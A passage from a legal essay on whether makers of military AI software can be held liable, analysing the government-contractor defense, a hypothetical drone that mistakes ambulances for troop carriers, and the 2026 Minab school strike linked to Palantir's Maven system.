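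In *Getz*, the plaintiffs pointed out that the Army had ordered a helicopter that could fly in such weather, and this one had failed to. The court answered that missing a general performance goal is not a failure to conform. Otherwise every accident caused by a design would defeat the defense, because no approved specification calls for a crash. The manufacturers could make this argument only because they had also followed detailed design specifications. A company with only a 95 percent target can't treat it as a general goal when the program misses it and also rely on it as a reasonably precise specification.

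Updates further complicate applying the Boyle conditions. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's efforts to get the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without the original contractor. If the Army retrains a model and the new version makes a fatal mistake, the contractor can say that it did not deliver that version. But approval of an old version should not protect a contractor that sends out an update no official examined.

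### What did the company know?

Under *Getz*, the warning condition is easy to meet. It was not enough for the plaintiffs to suggest that the manufacturers should have known of the danger. An Army field manual's mention that ice can shut down turbine engines was sufficient to show that the Army knew of the risk, although nobody had heard of it happening to this engine.

The common knowledge that image recognition makes mistakes seems too general to count as knowledge of the danger, though an AI company would rely on it. The manual in *Getz* described the same kind of failure with the same cause. The equivalent here would be knowing that the program confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk. Developers often know such things because they test their models on many kinds of input before release. If a company's own tests showed an error rate of 15 percent at dusk and it gave the Army only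 the 4 percent average, it knew of a danger that the Army did not.

It is less clear whether published test results would satisfy the condition, which concerns what the government knew. A figure in a technical paper that no procurement officer read may not count. In *Getz*, the Army's knowledge came from its own manual, its engineers and its experience as the only operator of that model. Because the contractor has to prove that it met the condition, it would be unwise to rely on publication when it could send the officer the results.

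The military sometimes knows more than the developer. Robinson points out in *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* that developers may know little about how armed forces use their models. If a company does not know that the military is flying its daytime program at night, for example, it knows of no danger to report.

AI companies have an incentive not to look for dangers, but they also face some pressure to look. Koesters and Lemons warn that claims about a model's accuracy can lead to suits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, and former employees can bring those suits. Evidence from those employees might also reveal what the company knew.

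A company that warns the government about a danger can still face a claim that it failed to warn the people using the equipment. In *Getz*, that claim failed because the Army was responsible for the operator's manual and chose its warnings. An AI company could not make the same argument if it wrote its own user guide and no official decided what went into it.

### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is a mixed-reality headset for soldiers. It is not a weapon, but its history shows how messy the record of a software-heavy project can be. Skubisz-Gonzalez recounts in *Has the law of products liability kept up* that the Army gave the project to Microsoft in 2018. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general warned that the contract, worth up to $21.88 billion, was at risk. The Army's only test for accepting the system was whether soldiers accepted it,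 yet the product description contained no measure of soldier acceptance. In April 2025 the Army let Anduril, a defense technology company, take over the contract and become responsible for software and integration, while Microsoft continued to supply the hardware.

Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that the defense would apply to specifications this thin. That may go too far, because the lack of a measure of soldiers' approval is weak evidence about whether officials reviewed the display or the battery, and under *Snell* the focus is on the part that caused the harm. The divided responsibility is a bigger problem for the companies. Suppose a headset shows a friendly soldier in the wrong place because Anduril's software misreads data from Microsoft's sensor. Each company may have an approved specification for its own half, but the defect is in the connection between them. Unless an official reviewed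 that connection, neither company can easily say that the government chose it.

### Three ways to misidentify an ambulance

In the earlier example, a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. The program gives each vehicle a confidence score and flags it as a target if the score passes a threshold. In tests on 1,000 troop carriers and 1,000 ambulances, the program flags 800 carriers and 5 ambulances with a threshold of 90 percent, and 950 carriers and 40 ambulances with a threshold of 70 percent. A soldier who has to confirm each target catches 30 of those 40 mistakes. The ambulance in the lawsuit scored 78 percent.

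Suppose first that the company supplied the program with a 90 percent threshold and a confirmation step. The Army studied the test results, decided that the program was missing too many troop carriers, and ordered the company to lower the threshold to 70 percent and remove the confirmation step. The company should win a suit over either change, as the contractor did over the missing relight feature in *Getz*, because the Army's instructions were precise, the program followed them, and the Army knew the risks. But the defense covers only what the Army chose. If the family can show that the program confused the vehicles because the company had trained it on almost no pictures of ambulances from above, and no official had looked at the training data, the Army's order about the threshold is no defense.

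Now suppose the Army asked only for 95 percent detection, and the company set the threshold at 70 percent to reach it. The requirement does not cover ambulances, so a program that labeled every vehicle a troop carrier would meet it. The company might have reached 95 percent with fewer false alarms by collecting more training images or adding an infrared camera. Like the maker of Scalia's air conditioner, it could then have satisfied both the Army and a state-law duty of care, so the defense should fail. The company's best argument would be that no available design could do better, so the Army's number forced the choice, or that officials later saw the 40 false alarms and accepted them.

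In the last version, the Army buys an unmodified commercial vehicle-recognition model, with the threshold already at 70 percent, and does the work of connecting it to the drone. The company has no good claim to the defense unless the Army examined the design before adopting it. Scalia's example of the stock helicopter and the earplug ruling both support this conclusion. The company may still win the case on ordinary grounds, for example because it sold the program for counting traffic and never intended it to choose targets.

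In each version, a program with the same threshold hits the same ambulance. *Mind the Gap* is persuasive about the first version, but its own exceptions exclude the third. Its forecast matters most for the second, because a military can be closely involved in a project through meetings, tests and milestones without ever choosing the feature that kills someone.

### Who decides on a safeguard?

In February 2026 the Pentagon told the AI company Anthropic to accept terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models or face a designation that would shut it out of defense work. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep limits on uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Trope reports that in late March a federal court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the central issue as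 who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on military AI. Who sets those limits also affects who can be sued.

An "any lawful use" clause would not give a supplier the *Boyle* defense, because it governs what the military may do with a model, not how the model has to work. A company that dropped its confirmation step to make itself more attractive to the Pentagon would have made that design choice itself. But if the company explains in writing that removing the step will lead to more strikes on ambulances, and an officer orders it removed anyway, the order is a precise specification and the letter is the warning. The company may also have little choice about obeying. Trope notes that a standard clause in defense contracts requires a contractor in a dispute to keep working and comply with the contracting officer's decision until the dispute is settled. The company could then truthfully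 say "the government made me do it", which is how the court in *Brinson* summarized the defense.

A company that insists on its own safeguard takes on more legal risk, because any failure of that safeguard would be a failure of the company's own design. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January announcements emphasized rapid deployment of AI. This haste also creates a risk for suppliers. If officials buy models quickly, with few meetings and little study of the design, suppliers will lack the record of review that supported the defense in *Getz*.

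## What else stands between a victim and the maker of a military AI system?

A company that cannot use the contractor defense may still win. The victims have to find a court that will hear their case, and then prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Each of these steps is difficult for foreigners injured in a war. A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows why.

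### The strike on Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials as saying that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

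US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that US officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. People decide whether to act on Maven's recommendations, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

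Most public information about Maven's part in the strike comes from officials who described the unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes their account. US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the neighboring base since about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Military staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The officials said that this overreliance on the software contributed to the strike,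 along with bad intelligence and old imagery.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. According to two people with knowledge of its contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

Anthropic's part is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude model does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, and that this use of Claude did not violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision.

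Iran says that lawsuits have begun. The state broadcaster PressTV reports in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that the government has submitted evidence to courts in those countries. A Serbian news item, *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje* (2026), quotes Iran's vice president for legal affairs as saying that some cases were under way and officials were still registering others. Bereaved families also spoke at a first civil hearing in Tehran, which PressTV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) covered on November 30. There is no known independent confirmation of the American case, and no known suit against Palantir or Anthropic.

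### Finding a court that will hear the case

If the parents of a child who died at Minab sued in the United States, they would probably prefer to sue the government, which fired the missiles. The combatant-activities exception of the Federal Tort Claims Act bars that suit, as does the exception for claims "arising in a foreign country". The second exception depends on where the injury occurred, not where officials did the planning, so the parents could not avoid it by arguing that the fatal mistake took place at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a suit by a Mexican doctor whose kidnapping American drug agents had arranged. The exception also applies outside combat. Human Rights Watch cites a case in which it defeated a claim over an engineer's death in a take-off crash at a US air base in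 what is now Canada.

The foreign-country exception does not cover contractors, so the parents could still sue Palantir. Palantir might then invoke the political-question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit used the doctrine to dismiss a suit over a 1998 American cruise missile strike that destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons, but the judges refused to review whether the attack was justified.

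The political question doctrine can protect manufacturers too. Israeli forces demolished Palestinian homes with Caterpillar bulldozers, killing the American activist Rachel Corrie and others, and relatives of the dead sued the company. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2007 because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, and a verdict against Caterpillar would have implied that the government was wrong to do so.

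The Minab parents have a narrower complaint. They do not need a court to decide whether the United States should have gone to war, or whether it should have attacked the base next to the school. They need it to decide whether a competent developer would have made the software check how old its records were, which is a question about engineering. The difficulty is that Palantir would blame the military. Its lawyers would want to ask why officers trusted the tool so much, and why Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, as Torpey reports. A judge who thought the trial would turn on those questions might refuse to hold it. (*Hencely* does not settle this, since it concerned preemption.)

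Getting evidence is a bigger problem. The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, even in a suit between private parties. Human Rights Watch expects the government to invoke the privilege when victims try to examine an autonomous weapon's technology. There is a close precedent involving the Phalanx, a naval gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Some of the families sued General Dynamics and other companies because the ship's Phalanx had not stopped the missiles. The government invoked the privilege, and two federal appeals courts, in 1991 and 1992, upheld the dismissal of the suits because the families could not prove a defect without secret details of how the system worked.

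Press reports would not make up for the missing evidence. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm the location of a CIA prison that journalists and a European court had already placed in Poland. The parents would need Maven's records of what it recommended and why, and the Pentagon could try to withhold them even though Bloomberg has reported the outline of the story.

The court would also have to choose which law to apply. American courts usually start with the law of the place where the injury happened, here Iran, though many will apply the law of another place if it has a closer connection to the dispute. Iranian law sets a standard sum for a death, called *diya* or blood money, which may be far less than an American jury would award. The parents would argue for the law of the state where Palantir designed Maven. Justice Alito's worry in *Hencely* about applying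 Afghan law would arise here too, but judges apply foreign law fairly often, with the help of expert witnesses. The dispute over which law applies would not end the case, but it would make it slower and more expensive and might reduce the award.

### Was the software defective?

When a car's brakes fail, a jury can infer that they were defective, but *Mind the Gap* points out that a civilian's death does not support the same inference about a weapon. The law of war permits attacks that kill civilians if the target is military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. If an autonomous drone destroys a troop carrier and kills a family beside it, the drone may have worked as designed.

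That ambiguity is smaller at Minab, where nobody seriously argues that the school was a lawful target. A United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. But a terrible result does not prove that Maven malfunctioned. It may have followed its rules correctly when it ranked a false record. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. A manufacturing defect claim would therefore probably fail, and the parents would have to challenge the design.

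They would also have to persuade the court that Maven is a product. *Mind the Gap* notes that courts had generally reserved the manufacturing-defect rule for tangible things. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed a design-defect claim over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, treating the app as a product for that purpose. Maven is a harder case because it is an analyst's platform that the government configures and fills with its own data, and Palantir could describe much of its work as a service.

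Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. *Mind the Gap* reports that courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test, so it is unlikely to suit targeting software. Under the second, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and usually considers whether a safer alternative was available. *Mind the Gap* argues that victims of autonomous weapons would struggle with this test too, because there would be few similar products to compare.

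The Minab parents can compare Maven's earlier design with a later one, a comparison that was not available at the time of the 2015 study. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Federal rules of evidence do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that would discourage companies from fixing their products. But if Palantir claimed that such a check had been impossible, the parents could use the improvement to show that it was feasible.

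Palantir would have better arguments than impossibility. One is that warnings take time to check, and officers in a hurry might start to ignore them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, and a checking feature catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the valid targets. Officers would then have to examine about 59 warnings to find the 9 mistakes. Most juries would probably think 59 extra checks were worth making to avoid a strike on a school, but the answer would be less obvious if the feature flagged half the list.

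The company's other argument is that an expert buyer had taken responsibility for the data. *Mind the Gap* cites rulings that rejected suits against the makers of custom-built trains and factory equipment, and predicts that judges will look to the military authorities who set a weapon's specifications. That argument is strong if the Pentagon told Palantir to leave out a check for old records or knew that Maven had none, but weaker if the subject never came up. Because users believed Maven would catch stale data, a victim might also claim that Palantir should have warned them it would not.

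### Who caused the deaths?

If the parents proved a defect, they would still have to show that the children would probably have lived without it. A check against public sources might have found the school, which had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but one limited to the military's main database might have found nothing, since the analyst's 2019 remarks were stored elsewhere. Even if a check had produced a warning, the officer who received it might have approved the strike anyway.

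To have a case against Anthropic, the parents would first need records showing that Claude handled the Minab file and that its output influenced the choice of target. Evidence that Claude performed badly on other targets would not be enough.

The officer's approval gives both companies another defense. In tort law, someone else's later decision can relieve a product's maker of liability, but generally not when that decision is the kind of mistake that made the product dangerous. Maven is meant to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, so its maker could expect busy officers to trust its recommendations. Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision addresses whether Anthropic's rules allowed the use, but it does not fully answer a claim that the software misled that human.

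The UN inquiry would help the companies more, because it found that the United States had acted "recklessly" and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The worse the military's conduct, the easier it is for a supplier to argue that nobody could have expected it. If the jury still blamed both the military and the supplier, the outcome would depend on state law. Some states let a jury assign part of the fault to an immune government and make the company pay only its own share. If damages were $10 million and Palantir were 20 percent at fault, the parents would collect $2 million. Other states could make Palantir pay the full $10 million.

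### If the victims were American soldiers

An outdated record could also lead Maven to recommend striking a building that American troops had since occupied. A soldier injured in such a strike could not sue the government either, because of *Feres*, but would receive military medical care and veterans' benefits. In a suit against Palantir, the soldier would have at least two advantages over the Minab parents. *Koohi*'s rule that nobody owes a duty of care to the enemy would not apply, and Palantir could not argue that the strike might have been lawful harm to bystanders, since American forces never mean to hit their own side.

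The other obstacles would remain. The sailors' families in the Phalanx cases were American, and courts still dismissed their suits under the state-secrets privilege. In 2009 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, dismissed a suit over severe brain damage a soldier suffered when a contractor's truck overturned in a convoy in Iraq. The judges held that the case raised a political question because the military had decided the convoy's route, speed and timing. *Hencely* gives an injured soldier a better chance of getting past preemption, but it does not provide the evidence needed to prove the claim.

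### The Alien Tort Statute

For more than four decades, foreign victims had another possible way to sue. The Alien Tort Statute (ATS), part of a 1789 law, lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law. Plaintiffs rarely used it until 1980, when the Second Circuit let a Paraguayan family sue a former police official over a son's death by torture. In *Sosa*, the case of the kidnapped doctor, the Supreme Court let judges keep recognizing a few modern claims under the statute, as long as the international rule was as widely accepted and as precise as those Congress knew in the eighteenth century. Plaintiffs could then rely on international law and avoid the argument over which country's tort law applied.

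In 2024 a jury found the interrogation contractor CACI liable under the ATS for conspiracy to commit torture and other mistreatment, and awarded three former Abu Ghraib prisoners $14 million each. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the verdict in March 2026. Three months later the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems Inc. v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the ATS for violations of international norms. The opinion left room only for the three offenses that eighteenth-century lawyers had in mind: piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe-conducts, which were promises of protection to travelers.

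The former prisoners tried to fit their claims into what remained. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts that they compared CACI to pirates, arguing that it had acted cruelly, for profit, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, but on August 28 it reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

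The Minab parents probably lost less from *Cisco* than the former prisoners did. Torture is a clear violation of international law, and the jury found that CACI had conspired in it. A company that negligently leaves a safety check out of its software has not obviously violated any international rule, so the parents would have had a weak ATS case even before June. *Cisco* also does not abolish claims under state tort law, and the plaintiffs in that case now argue that the trial court can still hear theirs.

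### Other ways to pay for the harm

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that a state using an autonomous weapon should pay for the weapon's serious violations of the law of war, even if no one intended them or was careless. Crootof reasoned that such a weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, while no one involved had the intent required for a conviction. A precedent for liability without fault between states is a 1972 treaty under which a country that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground.

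Under such a rule, victims would not have to argue about whether the code was defective or what part the officer played in the decision. It might not have helped at Minab, though, because Maven only recommended the target and people approved it. Crootof has since argued for a broader scheme that would cover civilian harm in war regardless of the weapon used.

A year before Crootof's article, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* had objected to a similar idea, a no-fault system like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States, in which victims would prove only that the weapon had harmed them. *Mind the Gap* doubts that many governments would agree to this, and that doubt seems justified. Some already pay civilian victims voluntarily, as Germany did after a bombing in Afghanistan, but without accepting legal fault. *Mind the Gap* also objects that compensation is not accountability, since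 it neither blames anyone nor deters future harm. The objection is right about blame but overstated about deterrence, because a defense ministry that has to pay for every such death has a reason to buy safer weapons, even if the money comes from taxpayers. Human Rights Watch wants a ban, and its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still cites the difficulty of holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law as one of the reasons.

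Congress could instead let victims sue suppliers under a federal statute. The statute could specify which failures create liability, cap damages, spare courts from having to choose between Iranian and American law, and provide a way for judges to examine classified evidence. The usual objections are that the risk of lawsuits would drive good companies out of defense work and that juries would end up judging military decisions.

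So far, Congress has done more to protect suppliers. The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. The first level of approval caps the company's liability at an amount of insurance that the department sets. At the second, courts presume that the company has the government contractor defense unless the plaintiff proves fraud or willful misconduct in what the company told the department. This is more generous than *Boyle*, because it can protect sales to private customers and does not require the government to have specified the design. But it applies only to claims arising from acts of terrorism, which the statute defines largely by harm to the United States. The Act could therefore cover an AI system that screens visitors to an American stadium, but it would not cover Maven's use at Minab.

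Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets the president authorize defense agencies to indemnify contractors (cover their losses) against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous. The victim can still sue and collect, and the government pays what the company's insurance does not. Indemnity addresses the fear that suppliers will leave, but it exposes the government to the costs that the majority in *Boyle* wanted it to avoid.

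It does not answer the objection about juries, but that objection has little force against a claim that a system lacked a check on old records, unless officials decided to leave the check out. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm when they order AI tools, and so do not get them.
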